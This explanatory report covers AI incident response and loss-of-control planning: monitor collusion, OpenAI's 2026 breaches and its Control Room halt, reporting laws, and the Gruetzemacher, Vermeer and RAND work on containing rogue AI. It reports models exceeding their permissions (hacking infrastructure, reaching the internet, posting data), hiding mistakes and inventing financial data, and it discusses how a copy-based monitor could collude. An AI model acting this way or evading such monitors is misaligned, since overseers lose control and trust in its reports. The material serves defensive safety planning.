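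The last problem affects even the small example above. An agent capable of planning a theft may also be unusually good at finding software flaws and deceiving the monitor, so the three probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied. Touzet and colleagues recommend collecting expert estimates in a structured way, checking the experts' past accuracy, and reporting the uncertainty. They add that a safety case can't replace this work, because it is an argument that a system is safe and isn't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each one is.

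Nuclear regulators also have difficulty estimating how often very rare accidents will happen, but they can at least inspect the reactor's design. For AI, giving a plausible range of failure rates and stating the assumptions behind it is more honest than giving a single figure. If the range is too wide to show that a system meets a safety target, a regulator could demand another safeguard or refuse permission until the developer has better evidence.

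### Models that check one another

AI companies use models to write training examples, grade other models' answers and look for misconduct. They need this help because people can't read everything that thousands of agents produce. However, models with similar training data and methods may share blind spots, which makes common-cause failures likely.

Mylius's example uses a weaker model and a second copy of the agent as AI monitors. The company trusts the weaker model because it seems incapable of scheming. The copy is better at understanding the agent's work, but it might collude with the agent and approve work it should report. Pumps and valves don't pose this risk of collusion, although they can fail together.

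If an agent sabotages 1 task in 1,000 and an independent monitor misses 1 case in 20, sabotage gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If the monitor is instead a copy of the agent, and the flaw that causes the sabotage also makes the copy approve half of it, sabotage gets through once in 2,000 tasks. The copy might still score very well on tests for other kinds of misconduct, so the developer could easily overlook this weakness.

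Developers can also use AI models for safety work other than monitoring. Anthropic's models found many of the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed, which probably made its systems safer than if people had searched alone. But if a model overlooked or concealed a flaw, a later model with similar training could also overlook it, or exploit it. Mylius suggests that language models could also do part of the hazard analysis, which would make safety depend on them at an earlier stage. The case study in which models falsified labels for AI monitoring shows how one model's misconduct could weaken the barrier against others.

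Nobody has published a figure for AI like the share of common-cause failures that Hauge and colleagues estimated for industrial equipment. Developers could start to measure it by giving several monitors the same known cases of misconduct and counting how many cases they all miss. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap, although many companies train on similar internet text. Some barriers don't depend on a model's judgement. An agent with no password for the payroll system can't open it merely by persuading another model to approve the request, and a person who checks a random sample of the agent's work may notice something that every model missed.

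## Detecting and halting an AI failure inside the company

When an AI system acts outside its limits, its developer usually still controls the computers it runs on and can stop it. The problem is still small at that point, and delay makes it worse, as with initial attack on a wildfire. OpenAI has published enough about its 2026 incidents to show which parts of the response take time.

### The incident cycle

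Computer security teams have a standard procedure for intrusions. The best-known guide, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed four phases in its 2012 edition: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The 2025 edition uses broader categories, but the work is much the same. An AI company can follow a similar sequence, with some important differences.

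| Step | What staff do | What is different about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Respond to an alert from a monitor or a colleague | The suspect is the company's own system, which has permission to do much of what it does |
| Confirm | Check the alert against logs | The model's explanation of its actions may be false |
| Halt | Stop the model's output and cancel its passwords | Many copies may be running at once |
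| Preserve evidence | Save the logs, the instructions and the exact version of the weights | The weights are evidence, but they are also the hazard |
| Find the cause | Look for the security gap and for whatever in training led the model to use it | Closing the gap leaves the model's tendencies unchanged |
| Restart or retire | Resume with new safeguards, retrain the model or abandon it | An earlier version of the model may behave the same way |

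Staff may need to halt a model before they confirm the problem. Suppose a half-hour stop costs $50,000 and an unchecked incident would cost $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 1,000. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue under observation to learn more, but this is riskier with an AI agent that can act faster than investigators can read.

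### The July breach and the August pause

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). The models also gained access to a limited amount of private data, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

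OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume.

The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other work continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

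OpenAI also set new time limits, aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when a short pause would do much less harm than an incident.

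### The incident of 20 September

The next serious test came a month later, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time since the first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
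| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Detection took much less than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed, and almost all the delay came after somebody had seen the alert. If the August rule for critical alerts applied, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But there was another failure in the connection between the alert and the stop, which a company would have missed if it checked only whether its monitor worked. Regular drills could have revealed this failure.

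After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. In the statement quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company attributes the decision to "we" without naming a person or committee. Before resuming, it required proof that the gap was closed and further staged attacks on the system to look for other gaps.

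OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). The wider pause may have been shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September. OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the incident rather than resume its training.

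### What the pauses cost

OpenAI describes the burden of the summer's security work only in general terms, citing substantial engineering effort and "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company also says pausing its most capable models hurt it competitively. Without figures for the idle computers or the lost lead over rivals, outsiders can't tell whether the losses from the pauses were large by the company's standards.

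The monitoring may set back the monitored work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. If the supply of chips for this work is fixed, the models lose about 17 per cent of their computing (20 units of every 120). Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the monitored work for two months, whereas the two pauses together lasted at most 25 days. However, the overhead varies between tasks and doesn't apply to all of the company's computing.

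### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has since begun training frontier models without live internet access, and monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company's strongest models continually test the containment, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. This should find gaps sooner than occasional inspections would.

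The company has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes the process:

1. A monitoring model examines what the other model is doing and, depending on the risk, alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
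3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The halt can take effect up to 35 seconds late because the software temporarily stores permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. Engineers call this "failing closed", and some industrial shutdown valves do the same when they lose power. But a fault in Control Room can then stop all the research that depends on it. If this happened often, staff would be tempted to bypass it, much as workers at Bhopal disconnected an alarm that sounded constantly.

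Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. Customer products run on separate infrastructure, which has its own way to take a model offline. Neither system can recall information that an agent has already sent or stop a copy of a model on somebody else's computer. Stopping such a copy may require governments' emergency powers.

### Why detection sets the limit

The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. The total time a system is loose also includes the time taken to notice the problem and decide. The table applies the new halt to several versions of the September incident.

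| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incident | 12 minutes | About 2½ hours, including the halt | – | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Staff decide when they acknowledge the alert | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Staff take the full half-hour | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 43 minutes |
| The monitor stops the job itself | 12 minutes | None | 35 seconds | 13 minutes |
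| Nobody notices for a day | 24 hours | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | 24 hours |

A reliable halt would have made a great difference in September, because the company already knew about the problem, but it would make almost no difference in the last case. Even in 12 minutes, an agent that sends one request a second can send 720.

Incidents that monitoring misses matter even more. Suppose monitoring catches 90 per cent of incidents, which then last 16 minutes each, and staff discover the rest after an average of 30 days. The average incident would last about 72 hours. Making the halt immediate would shorten that average by about half a minute, while catching 95 per cent of incidents would cut it to about 36 hours.

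Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a company can't assume that its detection rate will stay the same from one model to the next.

A company can avoid some of this delay by checking risky actions before they take effect. For example, software could hold every message to an outside address until a monitor approves it. This slows the agent down, and a monitor that would miss a problem afterwards may also miss it beforehand. Checking in advance makes the most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a file.

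### Other incidents in the summer of 2026

Several other organisations reported incidents during the same period. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had later paused some of its training. In August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website.

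The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says these included attempts to create false online identities and to add malicious code to a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they collected public data from the Department of Education, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Condon reports that the agents apparently disclosed no private information. OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the education department's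 site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases. Fried and Sabin describe models that uploaded files to public websites without permission, hid mistakes or invented financial data. The earliest case happened the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it.

Except for the July breach, these cases seem to have caused little direct harm. But the same behaviour could do more damage if an agent had access to more important systems. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, partly agrees but says the models' abilities also grew faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, ordinary security work may be the easiest way to reduce the number of incidents that monitors have to catch.

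### Who must be told

Three sets of rules cover the reporting of serious incidents. Two were in force in early December 2026, and the third, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| The same law, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
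| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as TensorFeed explains. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow:

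- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

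Most of the summer's incidents would probably not meet this definition, because nobody was hurt. The July breach might qualify under the last category, but lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI and what the tests were designed to provoke.

The EU code fits that kind of event better. It gives companies 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. However, the EU's AI Act requires every provider of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has been able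 to enforce this since August 2026.

None of these deadlines starts until the company detects that something has gone wrong. New York's starts only when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can also delay the report. The deadlines are also much too long for stopping an attack in progress, so a company whose agent has broken into another firm's computers should warn that firm immediately, even if the law allows more time.

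OpenAI's voluntary rules cover a wider range of cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, such as those involving other organisations, can take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI published its report on the September incident five days after it happened, but the company decides which cases count.

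### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with voluntary reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

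The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send it reports of unsafe situations and their own errors. Three features encourage them to do so:

- **A separate recipient.** NASA runs the system, so people don't have to confess to the agency that can punish them.
- **Confidentiality.** NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
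- **Limited protection from penalties.** The FAA generally won't fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days. Crimes and accidents are excluded.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and its analysts can alert the FAA, airlines or manufacturers to a hazard before it causes a crash. A similar system for AI could collect reports of minor incidents that fall outside SB 53 and warn other developers who use the same software or training methods. Chen said in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

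Confidentiality would be harder to achieve for AI than for aviation, where an anonymous report could have come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so rivals could often guess which one was involved. Detailed reports might also help someone repeat an attack. Developers could share technical details privately through an independent body and publish a shorter account of the consequences and the fix.

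The number of voluntary reports is a poor way to rank companies by safety, because it depends partly on how many incidents each company detects. If one developer has 100 incidents and detects 80, while another has 40 and detects 10, and both report all they detect, the first will report eight times as many incidents despite having only two and a half times as many. Penalising it for the higher count would discourage the monitoring that found those incidents.

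## Responding to an AI system outside its developer's control

Governments, cloud providers and network operators may have to work together to stop an AI system that is running on computers its developer doesn't control, perhaps by switching off services that millions of people use. No government has yet reported an incident on this scale, so the evidence consists of proposals, technical analyses and tabletop exercises.

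### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies incidents in which control can still be regained as accidental or adversarial, depending on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. It uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

An accidental loss of control results from the way systems interact. For example, thousands of AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow, even though none of them is trying to escape control. The problem stops once somebody breaks the connection between them, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset. US stock exchanges use circuit breakers that normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the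 S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close.

In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to whatever responders do. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials take increasingly severe steps, with more senior people authorising each one, and keep every restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

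The framework also has three classes of severity, which depend on how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic shutdown, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI across several industries, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
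| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher would use them only when humanity is about to lose control of its future. Because a false alarm would be so destructive, Gruetzemacher generally would not let an automatic system trigger them.

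Circuit breakers for smaller incidents are politically easier to adopt, and companies and governments could install them now, but they need careful settings. In January 2016 China introduced a stock market breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

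The framework works best for fast incidents with an obvious beginning. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control, but a circuit breaker can't quickly restore skills that people have lost over many years. Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to later work. A circuit breaker is easy to reset, so tripping one would often be a sensible first step in either case.

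### From containment to recovery

Gruetzemacher divides the work after detection into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the incident from growing by cutting off things an AI system needs, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, but the system may still exist afterwards.

Neutralisation removes the remaining threat. If officials restore services too early, they may have to begin the response again. After an accident, switching off whatever let the agents coordinate may be enough. An adversarial system may resist removal, so officials might have to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" and keeping them in it until checks are complete.

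Recovery has to repair the damage from both the incident and the response to it. Even a simple failure can take days to fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for several days. Gruetzemacher adds that speed is a poor measure of a recovery that leaves power concentrated in a few hands or limits what society can do later.

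Officials also need to know when a drastic measure is justified. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment once the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. That rule needs to account for the chance that the threat is not real or that containment fails. Suppose a shutdown would cost $60 billion, there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real, and the shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the incident would otherwise cause more than $600 billion in damage (60 ÷ 0.2 ÷ 0.5). If better backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, the threshold would fall to $200 billion. Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm, but the system may spread in the meantime.

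### When control cannot be regained

A response plan is useless if regaining control is impossible. Gruetzemacher therefore treats these cases as a matter of resilience, and wants governments to change conditions beforehand so that the same incident would be extremely damaging but still manageable. "Resilience" here covers more than surviving after a response has failed, since much of the work would make containment possible.

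Gruetzemacher gives the example of a robot whose hardware stops it from working unless people regularly renew its permission. Another example is a power station that staff can physically shut down, whatever its software does, and that restarts only after two people authorise it. Governments could also monitor equipment that can be used to make dangerous viruses, which would make it harder for an AI system to obtain a weapon.

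A second kind of resilience would make shutdowns less harmful. A country with emergency food, medical supplies and backup power could survive a long network outage more easily, so its leaders might be more willing to order a shutdown. The Fukushima evacuation shows how much harm an unprepared response can do.

Gruetzemacher argues that both kinds of resilience could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less confident of success. This is speculative, and the paper notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

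### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a hostile AI system had spread around the world and catastrophe was imminent. It covers three measures that could have global reach and that the country might be able to take alone at short notice.

One option is to shut down the internet, but it has no central switch. One way to do this is to persuade or force the large companies that carry international traffic to stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. Another way is to disable the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. This may be more practical, because twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them are based in US territory. But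 other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups might keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system may not need website names at all.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the busiest exchanges could disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. Any shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. Responders would lose a means of coordinating their work and would still have to remove the AI system.

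The second measure is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads detonated at high altitude, which might destroy the electronics that the AI system runs on. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The effect on data centres is very uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold. Power grids may be more vulnerable, so people could lose electricity and communications while the AI system survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate.

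The third measure is to release specialised AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power the hostile system needs. A second type would hunt the system down and delete it. These tools would probably damage infrastructure less than the other measures would, and responders could dedicate whole data centres to the hunters. But nobody has shown that such tools would work. A hunter would need great skill at breaking into computers and enough independence to compete with its target, which might make it another system that people can't control.

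Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a hostile AI system once it has spread worldwide. Specialised AI seems the most promising of the three options, though highly speculative. Vermeer therefore stresses prevention and advance planning with other countries. The pessimistic conclusion applies less to local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which Vermeer left out because they lack global reach. If responders know where the system is running, local measures would probably be more effective and do much less harm than global ones.

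### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior US officials who had to advise the president.

The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way elsewhere, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, but their motives are unknown.

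The best response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was an AI system, they needed China's help at once to secure networks and stop the system spreading. Mobilising against China would make that cooperation very difficult, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could ruin the response the following week.

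Players looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible for the crisis. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that they would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

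The players also found that they lacked several things:

- **Technical analysis.** They wanted experts who could quickly study an AI model and trace its origin, but noted that most of this talent works for private companies.
- **Selective shutdown.** They did not know which machines were most at risk, or how to switch those off without switching off everything.
- **Communications and backups.** The AI agents might have compromised ordinary telephone and computer networks, as well as the systems behind finance, food and health care.
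- **A line to China.** They wanted officials in both countries to be familiar with the danger before they had to act on it together.
- **A plan.** They believed the United States had not done the thinking needed to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down.

The exercise shows what informed people ask for under pressure, but not whether those measures would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the designers had decided in advance that the AI agents would spread worldwide. The field is also small. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

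### When to declare an emergency

A plan also has to specify when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, a company may keep trying to solve the problem alone while officials wait for it to ask for help.

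US nuclear plants have four emergency classes with criteria set in advance. Operators must normally declare an emergency within 15 minutes of receiving information that the criteria have been met. A similar scheme for AI might require an alert if a developer can't stop a system within an hour, and a national emergency if copies are running in several countries on computers that nobody can identify. People could debate the exact figures before an incident instead of during it.

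Somani and colleagues found other gaps that would make any threshold harder to apply. Governments and companies had not agreed on which abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs were. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. Detection is even harder for models that anyone can download, because users can modify and run them with little oversight. By the time anyone notices a problem, the AI system may control enough resources to make containment ineffective.

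They recommended a shared definition, procedures for passing a warning up to senior officials, and regular drills. Incident reporting laws have since addressed part of the problem, but an office that receives a report still needs someone with the authority to act on it. The choice of definition also matters, because Gruetzemacher's covers only cases in which regaining control is already extremely costly. It suits planning for the most drastic measures but would trigger an alert too late.

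### Powers and plans in late 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The largest AI companies would have to build the switch beforehand (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). The power would cover systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", and the sponsors cited the breach at Hugging Face (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

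Congress had not passed the AI kill switch bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote before the next Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump had threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects with support from both parties.

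The bill's switch would not reach copies on other people's computers, but governments already have some broader powers and plans that might apply.

| Place | Existing power or plan | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 1934 law lets the president close or take over wire communications facilities | Requires a war or the threat of one |
| United Kingdom | The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations | Existing law must be too weak or too slow, and the regulations lapse after 30 days |
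| European Union | The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine it for refusing | Applies to models on the EU market, not to copies running elsewhere |
| China | The government can restrict communications in a region during a major security incident, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI among the risks | Can't stop copies abroad |

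The American and British laws are much older than today's AI, and nobody knows how courts would apply them to a running model. China showed that a long regional shutdown is possible when it cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009. But that shutdown was aimed at people, who are easier to cut off than a system with copies in other countries.

Emergency planning is harder to judge than legal powers because governments keep some of it secret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to federal guides on responding to cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping American society withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher notes that the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide. In 2026, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published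 a study of gaps in the UK government's arrangements for AI loss of control.

Companies have started planning too. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and OpenAI has built its Control Room. A major incident would also involve organisations that don't develop frontier models, such as electricity companies and hospitals. A developer could include them in its drills and find out beforehand which of them depend on a model it might have to switch off.

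### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls these "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls them "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

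The players in RAND's exercise had wanted something like this. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

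Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that an agreement between leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. The two governments could start by exchanging test messages about fictional incidents. Officials would learn what the other side wants to know, such as whether a system is still spreading, without revealing how their own most advanced models work.

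### Hardening infrastructure or slowing AI

Gruetzemacher argues that hardening infrastructure against AI is politically easier than slowing AI development. A hospital with offline records or a power station with a manual shutdown is also safer from ordinary hackers, and hardening doesn't require AI companies to trust their rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to restrictions on the pace of progress. They would combine it with ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities.

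Hardening would also work no matter who built the dangerous system, unlike one developer's alignment training. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people, would also protect against criminals, hostile states and an AI company trying to seize power. With such defences, even models that anyone can download would no longer threaten human survival.

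But the political advantage of hardening is smaller than it looks. A policy can be easy to support and still not be carried out. Gruetzemacher notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters did not reward spending on preparedness, and owners of private infrastructure have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Meanwhile, some leaders of AI companies have asked for laws to slow their own work.

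It is also doubtful whether hardening would stop a far more capable system. Gruetzemacher's approach relies on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence cannot overcome. For example, software can't start a generator that somebody has physically disconnected. But each limit blocks only one route, and defenders would have to anticipate every important route a more capable opponent could find. Gruetzemacher accepts that listing these routes would take continuing work by many experts, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. People are also a weakness, since an AI system might persuade an employee to reconnect the generator. Many of the measures would also have little effect unless other countries adopted them.

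Even a partial improvement could be valuable. If hardening raised the chance of containing a loose system from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance that the response fails (g in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula) would drop from 0.9 to 0.7, reducing the overall risk by 22 per cent. Halving the chance of the system getting loose would reduce the risk by 50 per cent. Hardening would help more against AI systems that are only slightly too capable for today's defences, and hardly at all against one that could get around all of them.

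That uncertainty is a good reason to begin with measures that are useful even if no AI system ever escapes control, such as offline backups, emergency radios and manual switches. Specialised defences against a superintelligence are harder to justify until somebody can test them against a capable attacker. Governments that rely on them instead of slowing development run the risk that the defences fail the first time they are needed.

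## Which lessons carry over to AI

Lessons from leaks, fires and epidemics apply fairly well to AI accidents but poorly to an AI system that works against its overseers. The table compares hazards on six properties that affect how well prevention and response work.

| Hazard | Can it outgrow the response? | Can people see it start? | Does it adapt to the response? | Do barriers fail independently? | Can people undo the damage? | Can they afford a false alarm? |
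|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | Within minutes, but the stock on site limits it | Usually, if the instruments work | No | Partly | Buildings yes, deaths no | Usually |
| Reactor accident | Within hours | Yes, though gauges may fail | No | Partly; one flood can disable many | Slowly | A shutdown yes, an evacuation no |
| Wildfire | In strong wind | Usually | No | Partly; wind spreads fire and grounds aircraft | Houses yes, deaths no | Yes |
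| Epidemic | If many infections happen before symptoms | Often late | Slowly, by evolution | Partly | Not deaths | Isolation yes, lockdown no |
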